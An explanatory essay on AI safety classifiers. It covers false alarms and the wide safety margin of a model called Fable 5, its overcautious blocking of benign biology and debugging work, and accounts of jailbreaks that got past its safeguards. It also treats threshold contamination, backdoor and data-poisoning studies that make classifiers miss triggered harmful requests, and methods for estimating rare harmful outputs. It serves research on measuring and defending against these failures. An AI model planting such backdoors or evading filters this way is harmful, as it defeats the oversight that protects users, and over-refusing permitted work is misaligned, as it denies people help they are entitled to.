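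The write-up emphasizes that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, the subject it was presumably meant to catch. With 15 questions per subject, this is weak evidence of a real difference. If both subjects had the same underlying block rate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The gap between high-school biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance. If the questions were random draws from each subject (they were actually the first 15), the block rate would be at least 82% for high-school biology and at most 18% for mathematics, each with 95% confidence.

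An anonymous test is weak evidence on its own, but other evidence supports its biology result. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology questions, and Anthropic later confirmed that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The test's finding of no refusals on computer security is harder to generalise, because Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all cybersecurity questions, perhaps because its questions asked for practical work while the exam questions asked for facts.

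These false alarms come from the separate classifiers. According to the system card, the model itself rarely refuses harmless prompts in the areas covered by Anthropic's general usage rules. A test of the model's trained refusals could therefore find few mistakes even if the classifiers blocked a question about giraffes and natural selection, as they did in the exam test.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company expected these errors. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, and it calls this zone the safety margin. A wider margin blocks more of the harmful requests that look almost harmless, but also more of the harmless requests that resemble them. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

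A simple calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Let r be the probability that a particular request is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Blocking is the cheaper choice on average if rM is greater than (1 − r)F, which happens when

r > F / (F + M).

If missing a harmful request is a thousand times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests it blocks close to that threshold will be harmless. Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing reduces the harm of a false alarm, which justifies an even lower threshold. Anthropic hasn't published estimates of how bad each kind of error is, but its argument has the same form.

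For biology, Anthropic argued that M could be catastrophic and that r is hard to estimate. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. A skilled attacker can present dangerous work as this kind of research. Anthropic also wrote that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including users with no interest in biology.

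Critics mostly disputed the size of F. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people working on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help, and argued that concentrating these capabilities slows science. He was responding mainly to the hidden safeguard, but his point applies to the biology filter too. With a single value of F, interrupting a student's homework counts as much as interrupting a cancer researcher's experiment. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

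So the margin is easier to justify for a short period than for a long one. A laboratory loses little by going without the best model for a few weeks if it can use the previous one, but it loses more as the field comes to rely on the newer model.

### Disputed jailbreaks and a new classifier

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, concluded that the guardrail against cyberattacks had failed. Anthropic disputed this, telling SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that the demonstration had bypassed the model's conversational refusals but not its classifiers. The company also said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public.

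In a second case, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government imposed export controls on June 12 after learning of their report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

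Anthropic maintained that the technique had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not being paid. She called it "the model working as intended" in an interview with The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2026).

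The filter let through a request it was supposed to block, but Anthropic argues that the request wasn't really dangerous, so whether this was a miss depends on which threshold one uses. A wide margin between the two thresholds makes such cases more common, because it adds many low-risk requests that the filter can fail to block. It also makes it easy for a developer to excuse any embarrassing bypass by saying that the request fell within the margin.

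A severity scale written in advance would limit that freedom. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft scale with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, its severity is zero whatever the other scores. The same behaviour can therefore become less severe as other models catch up. The draft doesn't specify who should score a jailbreak when a developer and an outside researcher disagree.

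Anthropic also trained a new classifier on the technique described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but this is little evidence of how well it would block techniques nobody has reported yet. The company warned that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Rentier Digital reports that the day after Fable 5 came back, only 3 of 12 debugging tasks in a coding benchmark called BridgeBench reached it, and the other nine went to Opus 4.8. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate a rate for programmers in general. But Anthropic lists debugging among the benign uses its classifiers are not intended to block, so if these were ordinary debugging tasks, the blocks were errors even by the company's own rules. Closing one narrow gap had moved some of the false alarms to programmers, who are probably a much larger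 group of users than biologists.

### Changes to the filters in August and September

On August 7, Anthropic announced that an updated classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Users should now be interrupted far less often when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

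The 85% drop is also an average. If everyday questions had caused 85% of the biology fallbacks and the update had eliminated them all, the total would have fallen by 85% with no change for researchers. Anthropic's description suggests that the real result was close to this.

The announcement also gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a looser threshold. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

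The cybersecurity filter changed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that the newest safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and also that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different quantities. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which the filters on Fable 5 often blocked on purpose. Some interventions disappeared because Anthropic changed the rule, so a lower count doesn't show that the filter makes fewer mistakes in applying it. Penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities still go to an Opus model.

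### Rare questions or questions near the boundary

These false alarms do not appear to be failures in the input tail, even though specialist questions make up a small part of ordinary traffic. In the exam test, the filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and passed all 15 econometrics questions, although econometrics is more specialised and probably rarer in conversations with a chatbot. This suggests that the false alarms depended on how close the subject was to the things Anthropic wanted to block.

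Biology was probably not rare in the classifier's training data either, since Anthropic generates that data from its rules about what to block. At launch, the company wanted almost all biology blocked. Blocking a question about giraffes was therefore a false alarm when judged by harm, but it was roughly what the developers intended.

Tests of over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, don't always separate these two causes. The benchmarks that She and colleagues used contain harmless questions that a guard is likely to mistake for harmful ones. They measure errors near the boundary, so a high error rate on them isn't evidence that a guard fails on rare inputs. Comparisons between languages come closer to isolating the effect of rarity. Claude Opus 4.6's false alarm rate was only about 0.7 percentage points higher in Arabic than in English, a far smaller difference than the one between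 mathematics and biology for Fable 5. The two differences are only roughly comparable because the tests involved different models and safeguards.

More varied training examples may reduce false alarms on harmless requests that are merely unfamiliar. They can't help when a vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon would send the same words, because any filter that reads only the text has to treat both alike. Anthropic has begun to use information from outside the conversation, through verification programs in which security professionals and life scientists can get less restrictive filters once the company has checked who they are.

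## How much bad data a filter or its threshold can tolerate

Anthropic widened Fable 5's safety margin on purpose, but bad data can also move a boundary without anyone intending it. Developers use data first to train a filter's classifier and then to set its threshold. The two steps fail in different ways, and failures in setting the threshold are easier to analyze.

### A threshold set on contaminated logs

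Suppose an operator takes a million logged conversations, assumes they are all harmless and sets the threshold at the 1,000th highest score, so that the filter flags 0.1% of them. Any harmful conversations in the log will probably score near the top and take some of those 1,000 places. If a share ε of the log is harmful and outscores everything else, and the operator aims to flag a share q, the filter will flag only this share of the harmless conversations:

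(q − ε) / (1 − ε)

This reaches zero when ε equals q, so about 1,000 harmful records are enough to push the threshold above every harmless score. An upper quantile tolerates bad data only up to the share of records above it, which is 0.1% here, while the median tolerates about half. Very low scores do much less damage, because they would have to replace about 99.9% of the log to pull the threshold down to their level.

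The usual definition of breakdown requires a value to go arbitrarily far off, which a score between 0 and 1 can't do. In *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, Werner (2021) mentions two ways to define breakdown for bounded quantities. One is to count reaching the edge of the range as a breakdown. The other is to rescale the quantity so that the edge lies at infinity, as converting a guard's probabilities back to logits does.

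The next table shows the effect on a classifier that ranks every harmful conversation above every harmless one.

| Harmful conversations in the log | Harmless ones flagged | False alarm rate | Harmful ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.10% | – |
| 500 | 500 | 0.05% | 0 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 9,000 |

With 2,000 harmful conversations in the log, this perfect classifier would miss half of them. Real classifiers give some harmful texts middling scores, so their misses start rising well before the breakdown point. A good classifier is more exposed to this problem than a poor one because it ranks more of the harmful records at the top, where they affect the threshold.

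The opposite rule, which sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, is even more fragile. One harmless text with a very low score, mislabeled as harmful, is enough to make the filter block almost everything. But users would complain at once, whereas a threshold that is too high produces fewer complaints than usual.

### Cleaning the calibration data

There seems to be no published count of harmful conversations in the logs developers use for calibration. The final version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers would have refused 0.05% of live traffic, which gives a rough idea for one narrow kind of harm. If all the refused conversations were harmful, a log of a million conversations would contain 500 harmful ones with high scores, half of what a 0.1% threshold can tolerate. A guard model that also covers fraud, violence and harassment would presumably find more.

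Testers' traffic could be a bigger problem. The smallest of Anthropic's four bounty campaigns sent 198,000 queries. If these ended up in a calibration log of almost 200 million records and mostly scored high, they could break a 0.1% threshold.

The simplest remedy is to discard the highest scores, but this raises the false alarm rate when the log is clean. If an operator discards the top 1,000 of a million harmless records and sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of the rest, the false alarm rate will be about 0.2%. It's safer to check the records before removing them. In the Label-Trim method from *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), people label the m highest-scoring records, and the operator removes only the harmful ones. The false alarm rate then stays roughly at or below the target rate α if the log contains many harmless records and m is at most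 α(n + 1), where n is the number of records. For a 0.1% target and a million records, that allows about 1,000 labels.

This roughly doubles the tolerance. With 1,500 harmful records at the top, the labellers would remove 1,000 of them, and the remaining 500 would halve the false alarm rate instead of reducing it to zero. The method can't remove harmful records that score too low for anyone to label, but those records raise the threshold less.

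Another option is to build a separate calibration set. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, set their thresholds at a 1% false alarm rate on about 5,000 biology queries from public collections, filtered to be harmless. Only about 50 queries score above such a threshold, so 50 bad records could still distort it, but checking 5,000 queries is much easier than checking a million. However, the set no longer resembles live traffic. Harmless biology questions probably score higher than ordinary chat, so a threshold based on them would wrongly flag fewer biologists but miss more harmful requests than one based on general traffic.

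The cleaning step can also introduce errors. If an operator uses the classifier itself to decide which records are harmless, the classifier will remove the harmless texts that it wrongly scores as dangerous. The threshold should depend on those texts, so removing them will make it too low.

### Why the usual breakdown point misleads for classifiers

For a fitted model, breakdown usually means that bad data can make the coefficients grow without limit. One bad record is enough to do this in least-squares linear regression, as it is for the mean. The same definition gives absurd results for classifiers. Dong and Guo (2020), in *Breakdown point of penalized logistic regression*, proved that the coefficients of this common type of classifier always stay bounded. Its breakdown point by this definition is therefore 1, which seems to mean that it could tolerate the corruption of every record.

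*Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point* (Zhao, Yu and Liu, 2018) shows how bad data can make a linear classifier fail. Such a classifier computes b + β·x, where x is the list of input features, β the list of weights and b a constant, and classifies the input by the sign of the result. The direction of β matters much more than its size, because the direction determines which way the boundary faces, whereas multiplying b and all the weights by ten changes no classifications.

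Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with 200 points in two overlapping groups, centred one unit to either side of the true boundary. The best possible classifier gets about 16% of new points wrong. When they moved a single point about 240 units to the wrong side, three standard methods, including logistic regression, got about 45% wrong, which is close to guessing, although the methods' weights stayed finite.

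They therefore define the angular breakdown point as the smallest share of altered records that can turn the boundary by 90 degrees or more. In symbols, it is the smallest m/n for which

β̂ · β₀ ≤ 0,

where β̂ is the weight vector fitted with m altered records out of n, and β₀ is the correct one. At 90 degrees, the classifier may do no better than chance.

Many standard training methods set no limit on the penalty for a mistake, so a record far enough on the wrong side of the boundary makes the fit turn the boundary until the record is on the correct side. One outlier in the worst position can turn it at least 90 degrees from the right direction. Zhao and colleagues prove that the angular breakdown point, the smallest share of bad records that can do this, is 1/n for linear classifiers trained this way on n records, including logistic regression, standard support vector machines and least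 squares. The tolerated share therefore falls to zero as the data grow.

A loss with a ceiling C limits the influence of any one record. Suppose that the best boundary turned by at least 90 degrees has an average loss on the clean data that is higher by g than that of the best boundary overall. Then at least about

n · g / (4C)

bad records are needed to cause a breakdown. With g = 0.2 and C = 1, the classifier tolerates at least about 5% bad data. This guarantee assumes that training finds the best possible fit, which is hard to ensure because losses with a ceiling usually create many local optima. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, had earlier derived an exact breakdown point for one robust classifier, using a different definition of breakdown.

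For classifiers with a penalty on large weights, Zhao and colleagues prove a similar guarantee when the features are bounded, even if the loss isn't. Bounded features may protect linear probes like the one in Anthropic's final system, because language models usually rescale their activations, which makes a point 240 units out unlikely.

### Robust losses in neural networks

Most guard models are neural networks. There is less theory about these, and it mainly covers regression, the prediction of a number. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, prove that a network trained by least squares has an asymptotic breakdown point of zero. This means that, with enough data, an arbitrarily small share of bad records can push its predictions arbitrarily far off.

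Their alternative gives less weight to records that the model considers improbable. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a record whose error is r standard deviations gets a weight proportional to

exp(−βr²/2),

where β is now a setting between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a record four standard deviations off counts for less than 2% as much as one that fits perfectly. For any β above zero, the asymptotic breakdown point rises to 50%, the highest possible. The proof assumes that the good data follow the model, with independent errors from a distribution of known shape, and it covers most but not all kinds of contamination. The training algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the fit, and this may not be the best solution.

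Trimming, another robust method, ignores the records with the largest losses at each stage of training. If it keeps h of n records, the coefficients of a linear regression break down only when the share of bad records reaches (n − h + 1)/n, which is just over 10% if it drops a tenth of the data. But Okuno and Yagishita (2023), in *Outlier-robust neural network training*, found that flexible networks can fit outliers even under a robust loss. They added a penalty on abrupt changes in the network's output and proved that this keeps the output's total variation finite up to the same share of bad data, though finite variation doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

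The type of error also matters. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, explains that limiting each record's influence on the fit may be enough to handle wrong answers in the training data, but bad inputs call for a loss with an upper bound. In a filter's training data, a wrong answer would be a harmful request labeled "safe", and a bad input could be garbled or planted text.

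None of these theorems covers a language model fine-tuned as a guard. They also describe general failure, whereas an attacker may want a filter that fails only in one narrow case. Such a filter could have an angular error close to zero.

### Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied a failure of this narrow kind in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted documents in the pretraining data of language models to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

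They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output on 300 test texts with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled output.

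The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the poisoned share fell about 22-fold without weakening the attack. If the required number of documents really is constant, the share a model can tolerate falls towards zero as its training data grow, as it does for least squares.

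This experiment did not involve a safety filter, and gibberish is easy to produce and measure. Anthropic called the behaviour low-stakes in its summary and said the pattern might not hold for larger models or for getting past safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder to achieve.

Souly and colleagues also ran smaller tests on refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary examples, refusals of harmful requests, and poisoned examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so a normal safety test would not have revealed the attack.

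Later training can undo much of this. When the poisoned examples came first, fine-tuning on about 100,000 clean ones reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 had learned to switch to German when a trigger appeared, and about 100 corrective examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. But those examples targeted the specific misbehaviour, which a developer wouldn't normally know about. The study did not show that any of its backdoors would survive the full training of a commercial model.

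### Poisoned safety classifiers

In April 2026, Bowers and colleagues extended this work to safety classifiers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect requests related to biological harm, using about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. At all three sizes, about 32 harmful examples that contained a trigger and were mislabeled "harmless" were enough to make the classifier miss nearly all harmful requests with the trigger. These examples made up 0.4% of the smallest set and 0.1% of the largest.

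Bowers and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and data similar to what Anthropic uses for its own classifiers. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 67 of 100 harmful requests, and with 128 it worked on all 100. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact number of poisoned examples needed is uncertain. In some versions of the experiment, the poisoned classifiers did about as well as clean classifiers against ordinary attacks. Bowers and colleagues note that they used fixed sets of attacks, and that human red-teamers who adapt to the filter might have noticed a difference.

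An outsider couldn't easily carry out this attack, because it requires access to the training data. The study therefore recommends that companies restrict that access internally. Spot checks would also help, because a clearly harmful request labeled "harmless" should stand out. If 32 of 33,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. The chance falls to about 9% if the reviewer reads only 100.

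More data protects a threshold better than it protects a classifier's training. An attacker who wants to break a 0.1% threshold needs about 1,000 records in a log of a million, but 10,000 in a log of ten million. The number needed to plant a backdoor in a classifier seems to stay about the same as the training set grows. But a larger log gives no protection against harmful conversations that are part of normal traffic, because their number grows with the log.

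### Outliers that a filter needs to learn from

Ignoring outliers can hide a filter's failures during testing and keep the filter from learning about rare harms during training. Suppose 30 of 33,000 training examples show a new kind of harmful request, all correctly labelled, but the classifier still classifies them as harmless. Their losses will be among the largest in the set. If the developer removes the 3,300 examples with the highest losses, a tenth of the set, all 30 will probably be among them, and the classifier will never learn to recognise the new requests.

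A loss with a ceiling has a similar effect. Let u measure how confidently the classifier gives the right answer, with negative values for wrong answers. In logistic regression, an example's influence on the fit is 1/(1 + eᵘ), which approaches 1 as the error gets worse. The sigmoid loss, a common loss with a ceiling, multiplies this by 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), so the influence instead approaches zero. If the classifier confidently calls a harmful example safe, with u = −6, the example's influence is about 400 times weaker than in logistic regression. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, it reduces the influence of the kind of example the filter most needs to learn from.

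Developers can't distinguish these two cases by the size of the loss. They often take the opposite risk and give rare examples extra weight. When a new jailbreak appears, some generate many variations of it and retrain the filter on those. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this process can also amplify bad examples, causing serious errors when they made up just 1% of 6,000 training samples.

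A developer could reduce the conflict by using outlier scores to decide which examples people should check, as Label-Trim does for thresholds. The scores would have to come from a model that hadn't trained on the same examples, since a classifier that has learned a backdoor no longer gives the poisoned ones high outlier scores. People also disagree about labels, as they did for WildGuardMix, so a reviewer who deleted every disputed example would remove many of the borderline cases that a filter has to learn.

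## Harmful answers that appear only after thousands of samples

Even a model trained on clean data can occasionally give a harmful answer to a request that it nearly always refuses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, stated plainly, without jailbreaks. Each model answered every request once by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and 10,000 times by ordinary random sampling. A classifier built for the benchmark scored the answers from 0 to 1, and those scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

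| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These failures occur in the tail of the output distribution. The requests are ordinary English questions and instructions, and the models refused most of them under greedy decoding. Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, gave a harmful answer to one request under greedy decoding, but sampling produced at least one harmful answer to 56 requests. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples per request.

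The last column counts a request the same way whether one of its 10,000 answers was harmful or half of them were. The classifier can therefore add a request to the column by mislabeling a single safe answer as harmful. By the 3/n rule, a request with no harmful answers could still have a harm probability of about 3 in 10,000, so some of the 82% of requests that Olmo-3-7B handled safely in all 10,000 samples would probably fail in a larger sample.

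If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, sending it 10,000 times will produce one harmful answer on average. Few people would type the same request that many times, but a script easily could. A large provider can expect the same result when 10,000 people each send the request once.

### Importance sampling

Measuring such small rates directly requires many samples. If the elicitation probability is 0.0001, 500 samples have a 5% chance of including any harmful answer. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million samples per request.

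Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a different model, called the proposal, which misbehaves more often than the target model. The tester then corrects for the switch. For each sampled answer x, the tester calculates its probability under the target model, P(x), and under the proposal, Q(x). A judge sets h(x) to 1 if the answer is harmful and to 0 otherwise. With k sampled answers, the estimate is

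p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the proposal once in five. If the proposal makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, that factor is 2,000, so each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 samples from the proposal will be harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the target's actual rate.

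The estimate is right on average because if the proposal gives an answer 2,000 times as often as the target does, each occurrence counts for only 1/2,000 as much. This works only if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can. In theory, any probability above zero is enough, but a very small one can make the estimate useless in practice.

Suppose half of the target's harmful answers open with a warning. The proposal gives harmful answers with a warning 20% of the time, but harmful answers without one only once in a million samples. A test of 500 samples will almost certainly miss the answers without a warning. The estimate will then be about 0.00005, half the true rate, and the tester will have no way to detect the error from the data. About one test in 2,000 will include an answer without a warning, whose weight is 50, and the estimate will jump to about 0.1, a thousand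 times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over many tests, but a tester who runs only one can't rely on that.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the error. Let r be the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, and let D measure how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different harmful answers. The variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true rate, is

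(1 − r + D) / (r · k).

When the proposal amplifies all harmful answers equally, their weights are equal and D is zero. In the example with 500 samples, the standard error is then about 9% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million answers to reach the same standard error.

Real proposals don't come close to this ideal. Making the proposal more harmful raises r, but it can also raise D. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios of the target's probability to the proposal's for each token, so small differences between the models build up over a long answer. If the target gives each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the proposal does, the answer's weight is about 17,000.

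### How well the method worked

Angell and colleagues made their proposals by partly removing a harmfulness direction, like the one Aziz and colleagues used, from the target models' internal activations during generation. This made the models refuse less often. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they mixed the target's own token probabilities into the proposal's. They could also switch to the unaltered model after a set number of tokens, which makes every later probability ratio exactly 1. They chose the settings for each model using a tenth of the requests.

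This method requires no retraining, but it needs access to the model's weights, so an outsider couldn't use it on a closed commercial model. With 1,000 samples per request, most of its estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate rates of around 0.0001.

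The comparison is least reliable at these low rates, because 10,000 direct samples are too few to provide a good reference. If a request's true rate is 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that the samples contain no harmful answer. The researchers left requests with no harmful samples out of the comparison, and for the remaining requests with this true rate, the direct estimate would be 58% too high on average. When the two methods disagree at such low rates, either could be wrong.

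The researchers also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer fault.

None of these tests included an outside filter. A tester could add one by setting h(x) to 1 only if the answer is harmful and the filter lets it through. The proposal would then have to produce enough answers that meet both conditions, which could be much harder.

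### The same request in other words

To test how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok 3 paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. Grok refused to paraphrase the other four, which concerned biological hazards. The researchers asked only for paraphrases, not for versions that would get past a refusal.

Rewording many of the requests still changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one example, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases.

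The highest of 25 noisy estimates will often be too high, so the researchers checked the worst paraphrases by direct sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to its worst paraphrase. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is therefore real, although a few of the printed paraphrases leave out a phrase that made the harmful intent explicit, and a model might reasonably treat those differently.

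The probability of a harmful answer depends on how the user words the request, which makes it hard to think of a safety boundary as a fixed line between requests. If a developer accepts one harmful answer in 10,000, the same request can be under that limit in one wording and far over it in another.

The worst wording can also account for most of the average harm rate. If users choose equally often among 26 wordings of the Phi-4 request, and one has a harm probability of 19% while the rest are close to zero, the average is about 0.7%. That is almost 8,000 times the rate for the original wording. A tester who sampled the original 10,000 times would have only about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful answer. Sampling each of the 26 wordings 100 times would take about a quarter as many samples and produce around 19 harmful answers.

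So an answer can be in the far output tail for one wording of a request and common for another, even though both wordings look ordinary. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among untested requests.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testers who can see only a model's answers. The method predicts the share of harmful requests on which an attacker will succeed at least once in N attempts.

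The simplest prediction method uses each request's observed success rate. If an attack worked in a fraction f of the test attempts, the predicted chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. But if a request had no successes in 100 attempts, the predicted chance is zero however large N is, even though the true success rate could be as high as 3%. This method tends to predict too few successes.

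Feng and colleagues assume instead that the true success rates of all the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They estimate both parameters from the results for all requests together, so the requests with a few successes help to show how many others probably have low but nonzero rates. For large N, the share of requests on which the attacker has still not succeeded is approximately

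[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α determines how quickly this share falls. It is small when many requests have success rates close to zero. In practice, the researchers mostly start from the share they observed after n attempts and multiply it by (n/N)^α. If 40% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% should be unbroken after 1,000.

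They tested this on 159 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, using three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000. The Beta model's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. For one attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the Beta model predicted 89.4% and the simple method predicted 77.2%, while the true rate was 92.6%.

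Repeated attempts also changed the ranking of attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. A test with one attempt per request would have misidentified the more dangerous attack.

The Beta model is much harder to trust far beyond 1,000 attempts, because it implies that every request will eventually get a harmful answer. In the example with α = 0.3, only 2.5% of requests would still be without one after a million attempts. If the language model would never answer 10% of the requests, that prediction would be wrong, but 100 attempts can't distinguish a success rate of zero from one in 10,000. The fitted values also apply only to one combination of attack, language model, judge and set of requests. And because the attacker writes a new prompt for each attempt, the success rates reflect changes in wording as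 well as randomness in the language model's answers.

### Following a trend from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri describe another way to reduce the number of samples needed in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They blend a model with a version altered to refuse less by averaging the two models' logits before each token. The weight α, unrelated to the Beta parameter, runs from 0 for the altered model alone to 1 for the original alone. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common, then extrapolate the trend to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

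The extrapolation relies on the logarithm of the compliance rate falling roughly linearly as α rises. If the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.4, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8, the original should comply about 0.01% of the time.

They tried this on Qwen 3 4B with HarmBench requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The method had to separate requests with at least one harmful answer in 100,000 from those with none. It matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples. It also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the altered model as the proposal without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues made to control the weights. The test measured only how well the method ranked requests, so the estimated rates could be less accurate.

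The straight line was observed in one pair of models, and Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that it might not hold elsewhere. If the line bends near the original model, the estimate will be wrong however many samples the tester draws. Importance sampling doesn't assume a straight line, but it can fail badly when the weights are uneven.

### Training a proposal for rarer events

Yang and colleagues address uneven importance weights by training the proposal itself. In each round, they sample from the current proposal and adjust its parameters to make the rare event more likely. A penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model and strengthens when the observed importance weights grow too uneven.

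Most early rounds contain no examples of the event, so training follows a substitute signal that changes gradually. If the event is an agent deleting important data without permission, the signal could be the probability that the agent issues any delete command. The signal can cover more than the event itself, because the final estimate counts only true cases. But if it misses some of the ways the event can happen, the proposal may rarely sample them, and the estimate will usually be too low.

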